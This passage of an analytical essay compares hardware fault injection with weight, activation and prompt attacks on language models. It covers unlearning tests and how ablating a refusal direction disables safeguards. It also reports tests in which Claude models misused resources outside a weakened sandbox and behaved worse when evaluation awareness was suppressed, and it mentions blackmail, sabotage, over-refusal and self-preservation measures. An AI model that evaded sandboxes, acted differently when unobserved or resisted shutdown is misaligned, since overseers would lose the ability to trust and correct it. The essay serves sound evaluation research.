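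Five of the attacks changed only the text. Two used the model's gradients to choose tokens, one searched for text that the model found likely, and one had another language model propose and improve the wording. For the last, the researchers wrote a prompt themselves, claiming that the questions came from an answer key that experts had checked. The other six attacks changed the model:

- A perturbation of the vectors for the input tokens.
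- A perturbation of the activations at layer 5, with an $L_2$ limit on its size.
- Pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least.
- Brief training on harmless Wikipedia text.
- Two versions of brief training on biology papers, one that changes all the weights and one, called LoRA, that trains a small add-on.

Each attack had to work for any question. Otherwise an attack on the activations could have scored well by pushing the model towards the letter B whenever B was correct, which would have shown nothing about what the model knew. Both perturbations therefore acted only on a fixed sentence that introduced the questions.

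For their main result, Che and colleagues compared the more successful of the two versions of training on biology papers with the best of the five text attacks on each model. The training did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied attacks that most of the team had no access to, as a stand-in for attacks nobody has foreseen. The training did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 models.

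That result is about changes to weights. Perturbing activations did not give a similar upper estimate, but its success was correlated with that of the text attacks, meaning that models more vulnerable to one tended to be more vulnerable to the other. An attack can correlate with text attacks without giving a conservative estimate, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose prompts recover 2, 5 and 10 points of hazardous knowledge from three models. An internal attack that recovers 1, 2.5 and 5 points ranks the models correctly but underestimates what prompts can recover from each. An internal attack that recovers 40 points from all three overestimates it for each model but doesn't show which model is weakest.

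The correlations were also weaker against the institute's attacks. Che and colleagues still report a clear correlation for pruning and for training on harmless text, but not for the perturbations. The experiment doesn't support the claim that surviving an activation attack limits what prompts can do. A reader could easily take that claim from the paper's abstract, which puts both findings in one sentence as things that "model tampering attacks" can do. The result might have been different with a larger budget, since researchers can make an activation attack as strong as they like.

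### A cautious estimate that is too cautious

The next table gives the best version from each unlearning method, as the share of hazardous questions the model answered correctly.

| | No attack | Best text attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| The same with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
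| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The internal attacks gave cautious estimates of what text attacks could recover in all eight unlearned models, but most of the estimates were far too high. For representation rerouting, prompts recovered 2 points and internal attacks recovered 40. An evaluator who ran no tests and assumed that unlearning had achieved nothing would have put every model at 70%, which is also higher than the result of any text attack on the unlearned models.

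A model that resists internal attacks better than another can also resist prompts worse. Random misdirection lost fewer points to internal attacks than representation rerouting did (31 against 40) but more to prompts (8 against 2). A company choosing between the two for a chatbot from the internal results alone would have picked the one that leaked more to prompts. Adding latent adversarial training made little difference to how much either kind of attack recovered.

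These models probably still contained the knowledge, which would explain why so little training brought it back. In one version of the attack, a single update on 64 examples of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That update can hardly have taught the models the hazardous facts. This suggests a better argument for weight attacks than containment, which doesn't apply to them because a model with new weights produces different states from the same prompts. If a little training can't bring some knowledge back, the knowledge is probably gone, in which case no prompt can retrieve it. But the argument works only for things a model can lack, and a model could hardly forget how to write a threatening letter without forgetting how to write letters in general.

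### How far the result extends

The 65 models are less evidence than they seem, because eight versions from one training run resemble one another. Che and colleagues warn that their data points aren't independent, so the estimate holding for 60 of 65 models doesn't mean it has a 92% chance of holding for the next one. All of the models also came from the same original, and the researchers acknowledge that others may behave differently.

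They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine published versions of the same Llama model. Training on harmful examples again did at least as well as the five text attacks, except on one model deliberately trained to comply with everything. With only nine models, they found no clear evidence that internal and text attacks succeeded on the same ones. They also tried Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The internal attacks' success was correlated with Cascade's but tended not to exceed it. So the estimate was cautious for 64 of 65 models against published text attacks and for 60 of the 65 against the institute's attacks, but usually not cautious against Cascade. The tasks and models differ, but we would expect this order if the estimate holds only until somebody writes a better prompt.

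Internal attacks still helped Che and colleagues predict the success of the best text attack on a model. They based the prediction on the results of four other attacks, and its quality rose from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when the four could include internal attacks. They think the real benefit is larger, because their text attacks resembled one another more than an unforeseen attack would resemble any of them. Internal attacks didn't consistently help predict the success of the average text attack. Perturbing activations also took less compute, with 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for the best-known gradient attack on text.

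The nearest follow-up is *TamperBench*, which Casper also worked on. It tests nine attacks on 21 openly available models from several families, with 40 attempts to find good settings for each pair of model and attack. Eight of the nine attacks change the weights. Hossain and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, not whether internal results limit what prompts can do, but their main finding is relevant to that second question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst attack raised every model's score for harmful answers above 0.74 while leaving it mostly as capable as before. These models included five that their makers had specially hardened, one of them with latent adversarial training.

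The argument at the start of this section is about models that pass a strong internal test, and so far hardly any have. In the 2025 study, only models using tamper attack resistance came close. Prompts recovered just 1 point, which fits the argument, but these models could barely write fluently. Researchers need a useful model that passes such a test before they can find out whether passing protects a model against prompts.

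## Random faults, worst-case search, and what the numbers mean

Engineers who test hardware often inject faults at random, and the percentage that do harm estimates how often that kind of fault is harmful. Che and colleagues instead searched for the internal changes that did the most damage, and a percentage from such a search depends mostly on how good the search was.

### Two million bits, 9,560 flips

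Suppose a language model has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, and the computer stores every activation in 16 bits. A particle could then flip any of 32 × 4,096 × 16 = 2,097,152 bits for each token. An engineer could try every flip to find out what share of them would change the model's answer, but testing a random sample is much quicker.

Engineers had long injected random samples of faults when Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, complained that nobody quantified how much confidence the results deserved. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, reproduce their formula for the number of faults to inject:

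$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \cdot \dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, $t$ is a constant equal to 1.96 for 95% confidence, and $p$ is the engineer's guess at the share of harmful faults. If she has no idea, she sets $p$ to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, $n$ is about 9,560. If 300 of those flips change the answer, she estimates the share at 3.1%, and in at least 95% of such campaigns the true share will be within one percentage point of the estimate.

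Once the number of possible faults is large, increasing it barely changes how many injections the engineer needs. A 500-token prompt has about a billion bits to flip and needs 9,604 injections, compared with 9,560 for a smaller set of possible faults. Reducing the margin of error from 1 percentage point to 0.1 on the same prompt raises the number to about 960,000.

A margin of one percentage point is also wide when harm is rare. If none of the 9,560 flips does any harm, the engineer can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 0.03%, but about 660 of the two million bits could still be harmful.

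The formula gives a figure for the whole model but very little information about its parts. Ruospo and colleagues checked this on two small image classifiers by injecting every possible stuck-bit fault in the weights. One network had 17 million such faults and the other had 141 million, and the experiments ran for 37 and 54 days. They then drew random samples that should have given a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. For the smaller network, this took 16,625 faults, of which only 27 fell in the first layer. The average margin for a single layer was 1.57 points in that network and 3.28 in the other. Sampling each layer separately reduced the average to 0.19 points in the smaller network, but required 307,650 faults.

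The same thing happens with activations. If the engineer spreads 9,560 flips over 32 layers, each layer gets about 300, and the margin of error for one layer is nearly 6 percentage points. She would need about 268,000 flips to reduce the margin to one point in every layer.

She has to sample times as well as places, because a particle's effect on an activation is brief. *Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis under ISO 26262, describes picking random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle. For a language model, the equivalent pair would be a bit and a token.

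### Bit flips in language models

Hardware reliability researchers already inject faults into neural networks this way. The engineering conventions apply directly to their work, even when the researchers corrupt activations. A particle striking the hardware can produce the corrupted state, so nobody has to find a prompt that does. Earlier tools include NVBitFI, which injects faults into programs on NVIDIA's graphics processors; PyTorchFI, which Ruospo and colleagues used; and LLTFI, which traces faults through language models.

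In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, three openly available models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion parameters. They used 13 standard tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming, and repeated the experiment ten times for each question. A flip in an activation represented a fault in the arithmetic circuits, and a flip in a weight represented a fault in memory. In the golden run, the same model had no flip and always chose the top-scoring token.

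The timing of the flip mattered a great deal. These are Phi's scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that it answers correctly 84.0% of the time without a fault:

| When the fault occurs | One activation bit flipped | One weight bit flipped |
|---|---|---|
| While the model reads the prompt | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| While it generates the first token of the answer | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Later | 84.0% | 84.0% |

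Later faults do no harm here because the first token already contains the answer. In mathematics and programming, where answers are long, they can.

These scores understate how many flips changed an answer, because a flip can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If 6% of runs go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 5 points.

The position of a flip also mattered. On another test, flips in Phi's first 29 layers left its accuracy between 81.3% and 82.2%, while flips in the last three brought it down to about 80.3%. Huang and colleagues think later layers can partly correct an error, so an error near the end has few layers left to correct it. Within the last layer, the step that compresses a long vector into a shorter one was the most sensitive.

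The most important choice was which bit to flip. These models used float16, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Flipping the lowest bit of an activation of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping bit 14, the top bit of the exponent, changes it to 32,768. Phi scored 62.8% on BoolQ with flips at bit 14 and at least 80.5% with flips anywhere else. At some of the other positions it scored as high as 92.9%, well above its 84.0% without a fault, so this experiment was probably noisy or used different questions, but the drop at bit 14 is too large for that to explain.

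The share of harmful flips therefore depends on how the tester picks the bit. Suppose that flips at bit 14 change the answer 25% of the time and all other flips 1% of the time:

| How the tester picks the bit | Share of flips that change the answer |
|---|---|
| Any of the 16 bits, with equal probability | 2.5% |
| Any of the five exponent bits, with equal probability | 5.8% |
| Always bit 14 | 25% |

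All three percentages are correct, and the tester could measure each to within one percentage point. That margin covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that she sampled from the wrong set of faults.

Giving every bit an equal chance of flipping is a reasonable model of particles that strike stored activations at random. It is less reasonable for faults in arithmetic circuits, where one strike can corrupt several bits, as Mirkhani and colleagues found in ordinary processors. Many graphics processors also correct single flipped bits in memory, so Huang and colleagues tried flipping two bits of the same weight. This lowered Phi's average score from 64.0% with one flip to 61.9%.

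### How often the fault occurs

An engineer multiplies the share of faults that cause errors by the fault rate to get the risk. Suppose a graphics processor has one activation flip every 10,000 hours and 2% of flips change an answer. Flips would then cause a wrong answer about once every 500,000 hours on each processor, or once every 50 hours at a company with 10,000 processors.

Huang and colleagues inject a flip into every run and don't estimate how often flips occur in practice. This matters when they recommend protections. One of these uses integers instead of float16 in the sensitive compressing step, because a flipped bit does less damage to an integer. Integers are also less precise, so the model gets slightly worse when nothing is wrong. The figures for Phi on a set of school science questions are:

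| | No fault | One flip |
|---|---|---|
| Without the protection | 85.20% | 81.76% |
| With the protection | 84.39% | 83.01% |

The protection costs 0.81 points when there is no fault and gains 1.25 points when there is one. If a flip occurs in a share $q$ of runs, the overall change in accuracy is

$$1.25\,q - 0.81\,(1-q)$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above 39%. A computer that corrupted two runs in five would be replaced, so on these figures the protection makes the model less accurate in any realistic use. The protection might still be worthwhile if a wrong answer caused by a fault were far more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

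They also suggest putting more worked examples in the prompt. Going from no examples to ten raised Phi's accuracy after a flip from 78.5% to 81.8%, while its accuracy without a fault stayed about the same. But a longer prompt takes more computing, so particles can cause more flips during the run. If the ten examples make the run five times as long, the harm per flip has to fall by 80% to break even, and here it fell by roughly half. Judging the longer prompt only by accuracy after a flip is the same mistake as judging the protected bubblesort program by the share of faults it survives. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) examines how such comparisons go wrong.

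A third suggestion, which looks better, is for the model to generate the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two differ. In the experiments, this caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by only 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored results from reading the prompt, which both attempts use.

### Five hundred and sixty-one dangerous faults

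Random fault injection is a poor way to find rare hazards. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) report that 5,000 random experiments on self-driving software, run over several weeks, produced no hazards. A guided search then found 561 critical faults in less than four hours.

Their search measures safety as the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if this difference is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it. Simulating every fault would take too long, so they trained a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, to predict what the car would do next if a given variable were wrong. They applied it to recordings of fault-free drives and simulated only the faults it predicted to be critical.

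The worst moments for a fault were easy to understand afterwards. In one drive, a fault could cause a collision by removing a pedestrian from the software's data when the software first registered them, or by making the car accelerate when it then began to brake. At most other moments, the software had time to recover. In one experiment, the throttle was wrong for 30 frames in a row, and the car braked afterwards to compensate.

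In the simulator, 460 of the 561 faults predicted to cause a hazard did so, which means 82% of the predictions were correct. Those 460 known hazards are 0.16% of the 295,200 possible faults in the search, which covered 41 types of fault at 2,400 moments in each of three simulated city drives.

A random sample of 5,000 faults from that list would contain about eight of the 460, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 2,400, so the random experiments evidently sampled something else. They included 2,400 bit flips in graphics processors running NVIDIA's driving software on simulated motorways, whereas the search tested Baidu's software in cities. Some of the other random experiments set variables to random values, while the search used extreme ones. The contrast between 561 and none therefore partly reflects differences in the faults and the driving software.

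Simulating the whole list would have taken about five years. Finding the critical faults and then simulating them took 58 hours, which is still about 760 times faster. Jha and colleagues claim a factor of 3,690, but they leave out the 54 hours of simulation and compare searching all three drives with exhaustively testing one.

Even the 0.16% isn't a failure rate, because it is calculated as if a throttle stuck at its maximum for one frame were as likely as a misread lane marking, and nobody has measured how often either happens. An engineer who knew the rate of each fault could add up the rates of the faults behind the 460 hazards to get a lower limit on how often single faults of these kinds would endanger someone on those drives.

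### When a guided test can still give a rate

A tester can look harder in dangerous places and still estimate a rate, provided she knows how much she has favoured them. In the speed limiter at 100 km/h, 12.5% of random flips are hazardous, because only the leftmost of the limit's eight bits matters. Suppose the tester flips that bit in 500 of her 1,000 runs because she suspects it. She gets 500 hazards, or 50%. But she chose that bit four times as often as a particle would, so each of those runs should count for a quarter:

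$$\frac{500 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{1000} = 12.5\%$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. To use it, the tester needs to know the probability of each fault in service and the probability that she would inject it.

An activation attack searches for perturbations that increase the loss, rather than drawing them from a known distribution. No one can say how often the perturbation it finds occurs in service. But Mishra and colleagues proved that if users can reach a model only through text, that exact perturbed state almost surely never occurs.

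### One direction among 4,096

Search makes such a difference in a neural network because a layer's activations can move in so many directions. Suppose the score of the toy model from earlier sections is a weighted sum of 4,096 activations instead of two. Suppose also that a perturbation of length 1 in the most damaging direction is just enough to bring the score to zero and stop the model from refusing.

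A random perturbation mostly changes things that hardly affect the score. Its typical movement in the damaging direction is its length divided by $\sqrt{4096}$, which is 64. It is also as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The success rates are therefore very different:

| Length of the perturbation | Worst direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | practically 0% |
| 1.1 | 100% | practically 0% |
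| 20 | 100% | 0.07% |
| 64 | 100% | 16% |
| 200 | 100% | 37% |

This model survives 99.93% of random perturbations of length 20, but an adversary can make it fail with a perturbation of length 1. An evaluator could call it robust based on the first result or fragile based on the second. Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but random noise is a weak attack on them for much the same reason.

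### Random and chosen perturbations of the same size

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of perturbation in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They gave 100 harmful requests to 12 openly available models and perturbed every layer's activations, one layer at a time, for a total of 43,200 attacked answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. On four of the models, they also tested perturbations chosen to make a harmful answer more likely.

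They report both the attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer and the share of requests for which it worked on at least one layer.

| | Best layer, random | Best layer, chosen | Any layer, random | Any layer, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to refuse | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
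| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to refuse | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

Before the attack, the two models trained to refuse almost never gave an unsafe answer. With random noise in one layer, they gave unsafe answers to many requests. This is less surprising given that the noise was very large. Gu and colleagues scaled each perturbation to match the average and spread of the activations, which makes it as long as the activation vector itself. It is hard to agree with their description of these shifts as small. This experiment is closer to the bottom row of the previous table than to the top.

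The "any layer" figures look alarming partly because each request gets many attempts. With the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, if each attempt worked only 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work for 97% of requests. Gu and colleagues found that the same requests tend to succeed at several layers, so the attempts aren't independent and the real success rate per attempt is probably higher than 10%. But 96% is not the chance that a random disturbance makes the model unsafe.

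The "best layer" figures have a milder version of the problem, because the researchers picked the layer after seeing the results. With 100 requests, the margin of error for a single layer is about 10 percentage points, so the highest of the 32 figures is likely to have been raised by chance.

The chosen perturbations weren't the worst possible either. In the base version of Llama, they were slightly less effective than noise at the best layer (64% against 69%), whereas the worst possible perturbation would be at least as effective as any random one of the same size. Gu and colleagues calculated each direction in a single step, and a longer search would presumably have found more effective ones.

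They also collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which the random attack had already worked. They trained several models on perturbed activations using 60% of these cases, and tested them on the other 40%. For one small Llama model, the attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28%. For the Llama-3.1-8B that refuses, it fell only from 35% to 30%. A collection of successful attacks is useful for checking whether a repair works, but its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary harmful requests because it leaves out the cases where the attack failed. The test also used the same kind of random perturbation as the training, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined adversary.

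### What to report after a search

An evaluator who searches for the worst perturbation should report how hard she searched, what limits she set and the smallest perturbation that succeeded. For example, she might say that she attacked 200 harmful requests at layers 8, 16 and 24, one layer at a time, with 20 random starting points and 100 steps from each, and allowed changes of up to 20% of the activation vector's length. She might then report that the smallest successful change was 4% of that length, and that less than 11% was enough for half of the requests.

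The 4% is an upper limit on the smallest change that works, so a better search can only lower it. An evaluator who searches carelessly therefore makes the model look stronger, even though people usually expect a worst-case test to err on the side of caution.

She can check how far to trust the figure by reporting it at several levels of effort. If the smallest successful change was 9% after 10 steps, 5% after 50 and 4% after 100, it was still falling, and a longer search would probably find something smaller. If it stayed at 4% from step 10 onwards, more of the same search is unlikely to help, although a different kind of search might. The figures for two models are comparable only if she ran the same search with the same effort on both.

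If no attack succeeds, the evaluator can report only the effort spent and the limits of the search. That is still useful, much as a smartcard's rating reflects how much work competent attackers put in. But readers need some reason to think the search could have succeeded, so the evaluator can also run it on a model with a known weakness, such as a planted backdoor, and report whether it finds the weakness.

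Random perturbations of the same size are also worth including. If they work nearly as well as the search, either the search is poor or the perturbations are so large that almost any of them would break the model.

She can report the share of requests for which the attack worked, as long as she says that it applies to those 200 requests, within that budget and after that much searching. If she drew the requests at random from a larger set, she can also use the sampling formula to estimate how many requests in that set her attack would work on. To turn that estimate into a number of harmful answers per million conversations, she would need to know how often something in ordinary use pushes the activations that far in that direction, which she cannot learn from any amount of searching.

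## Whether a language model has a protection to test and a safe state to reach

The speed limiter can pass or fail a fault-injection test because it has a named mechanism, a safe state and a time limit for reaching it. The protection is also partly separate from what it protects, so one fault is unlikely to disable both. It is less clear whether a language model has any of these.

### Refusal as a mechanism

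The obvious candidate for a language model's safety mechanism is refusal. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), appeared to have located it. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, as for a steering vector, and removed that direction from the activations at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

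Here $x$ is an activation vector and $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing after the researchers removed this direction. When the researchers added it instead, the models refused harmless requests.

The toy model from earlier sections refuses when its score, 4 times the first activation minus 3 times the second, is positive. Here $\hat{r}$ is (0.8, −0.6). Removing it changes the activations 2 and 1 to 1.2 and 1.6, which lowers the score from 5 to 0. The score becomes 0 for every other prompt too, so the model never refuses.

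Removing the direction is like the run in which Piper and colleagues switched off their timing monitor. It shows that the direction makes a difference, but the protection didn't fail a test, because it was disabled beforehand. With an open-weight model, anyone can disable it this way.

Later work has made the mechanism of refusal harder to identify. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises two revisions to the earlier account, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising a harmful request and for refusing it, and a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those due to the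 model's lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

Zhao's result is the most useful to a tester because it splits refusal into a detector and a response. In a car, similarly, the limiter's comparison may work while the lamp's bulb is broken. If a jailbroken model still detects harm, the developer needs to repair the link between detection and response, and more training on what counts as harmful may achieve little.

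Training against activation attacks doesn't necessarily make a model's refusal mechanism harder to remove. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compares three versions of Llama 2 7B after removing each one's own refusal direction. The version with latent adversarial training still refused 16.9% of 520 requests, the original 20.4%, and a version trained against attacks on the input tokens' vectors 38.1%. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. Latent adversarial training also concentrated more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions (about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original), which should make refusal easier to find.

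Engineers would also ask how anyone would find out that the protection had stopped working. A model without its refusal direction can still answer harmless questions, so the loss is a latent fault until someone makes a harmful request. A company could check for it by regularly sending the model requests it should refuse, much as a chip runs a self-test.

### When refusing or stopping is safe

Refusing is usually harmless for a model that only writes text, but there are important exceptions. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would never direct anyone to human help. The safe state for that conversation is a particular kind of answer, which somebody has to specify.

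Specifying a safe state is harder when a model acts through tools. For example, an agent might move customer records to a new server by deleting each record from the old server and then writing it to the new one. If the agent stops between those steps, the record is lost. The agent can stop safely before the deletion or after the write, but only the task's designers can be relied on to know that. They could also make it safe to stop at any point by having the agent write each record to the new server before deleting the old copy.

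An agent's time limit is better counted in actions than in seconds. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one category of incident in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Once the website has received the form, how quickly the model stops no longer matters. A protection has to act between the model choosing an action and the software carrying it out.

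Some monitoring, by design, happens too late to bring a conversation to a safe state. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation immediately after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss. The system blocks nothing, but it passes its flags on for review, which can help a company find people who misuse the model.

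The nearest thing to a defined safe state in current products is a fallback to another model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when safety classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5.2, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This resembles a car that limits its engine power after a fault so that the driver can still get home. A tester can send a request that should trigger the fallback and check which model replied, but she still has to find out whether the older model's reply is safe.

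### Protections outside the model

Refusal is poorly separated from the rest of a language model. The same weights generate the answers and determine whether the model refuses, and a prompt that changes how the model interprets its task can change both. Claude's assessment of its own conversations has the same weakness, since a user who has misled Claude may also have distorted that assessment.

An external classifier is a separate component that reads the exchange and can block it. Testers can evaluate it conventionally, by counting how many harmful exchanges it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. They can also switch it off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. A tester with access to both can send the same request to each and see what the safeguards changed.

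Separating two protections doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Suppose a model complies with 10% of a set of attacks and a separate classifier misses 5% of them. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of the attacks get past both. If every attack that the classifier misses also works on the model, the figure is 5%. Attackers will look for prompts that get past both, so a tester should measure the combined failure rate directly.

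Testers also need to report which protections were running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is a good reason to examine those safeguards closely, but it doesn't show how often the production system complies with such requests.

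The protection most clearly separate from the model is a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the model's actions can reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic says in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control. To test a sandbox, a tester can replace the model with a script that tries every forbidden action.

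Anthropic has also done the reverse and weakened the sandbox to see whether the model stays within its limits anyway. An engineer would recognise this method of disabling one layer of protection to test another. In the evaluation, called Siren, Mythos 5 misused resources outside the permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rates for the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 were between 0.6% and 1.6%.

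The improvement is hard to interpret, however, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 also flagged suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model.

### Hiding the test from the model

Suppose the car's software can tell when the car is on a test bench, because the front wheels turn while the rear wheels stand still. It stores this in a variable, and the limiter works properly only when the variable is true. Ordinary bench tests would never reveal the problem. An engineer with a debugger could set the variable to false, leave the car on the bench, and watch the limiter fail.

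Developers of language models now try something similar when they identify a direction in the activations that represents being in a test, subtract it while the model runs, and check whether the model behaves worse. This is the use of activation changes closest to engineering practice, because the researcher names the signal in advance, has a specific hypothesis about what it does, and compares the result with an unaltered run. The altered state is also meant to resemble the model's state in ordinary use, which avoids part of the objection about unreachable states.

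The most detailed account is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The researchers obtained some directions by contrasting pairs of statements, such as one in which the assistant is being tested and one in which it is having a conversation. They took others from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features that people can often interpret. They then suppressed one direction at a time during tests in which the model was tempted to do something wrong, such as delete evidence.

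| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested, unaltered | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression | Misaligned actions, older Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

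The control directions are the best part of the experiment. On the first test, Anthropic's researchers perturbed the model along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. However, the 8–9% is the highest of several results, and most of the other directions produced between 0% and 5%.

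A second explanation is that the suppressed direction also represents something else. Tests with random directions can't exclude this. One of the most effective features in a related set of tests represented fake or suspicious content. A model without it may stop suspecting a test, but it may also become less suspicious of wrongdoing. Anthropic considered a version of this explanation and thought it less likely, because the directions didn't seem to represent good or bad behaviour.

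Altering the model also had side effects. The researchers chose the strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that unaltered models usually give when they misbehave in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the change may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. The features also predicted misbehaviour in unaltered runs, but too weakly to explain most of the variation.

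The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has better controls and a more systematic choice of strength. Anthropic made the control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving. It set the strength to about a tenth of the average length of the activation vectors in the middle layer, roughly the most it could use before the output became noticeably more garbled. By comparison, Gu and colleagues used random perturbations as long as the vectors themselves.

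Of the four test-awareness directions, only the one contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, but the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of an unaltered Sonnet 4.5. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes in the tests stayed near zero under every condition.

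Those near-zero rates are less reassuring because the suppression did not fully work. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The suppression nearly eliminated explicit remarks about being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of runs. Anthropic's researchers had only weakened the signal, unlike the engineer with the debugger, who knows that her variable is false.

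They also point out that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, both in tests and in real use. If so, the researchers would have removed part of the protection instead of the equivalent of the test-bench variable, and the altered model would look worse than the one people use.

### Checking the check

A researcher can test the suppression method on a model whose reaction to tests she already knows. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models for this purpose to act differently during evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a particular marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a sentence to the model's instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every set of prompts. Steering the model's activations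 reduced it less. If the same is true of commercial models, a small effect from steering may only mean that the steering was too weak to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated.

Experiments on open models give further reasons for caution. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness left one model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while strengthening it reduced the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. But words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unaltered answers, so there may have been little to suppress. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model towards flattery increased its test awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. The name researchers give a direction therefore does not reliably describe everything it affects.

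Anthropic's later system cards pay increasing attention to test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, describes similar results for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In both, cooperation with misuse increased, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. By November 2026, there was more evidence of how often test awareness occurred than of its effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that internal evidence linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

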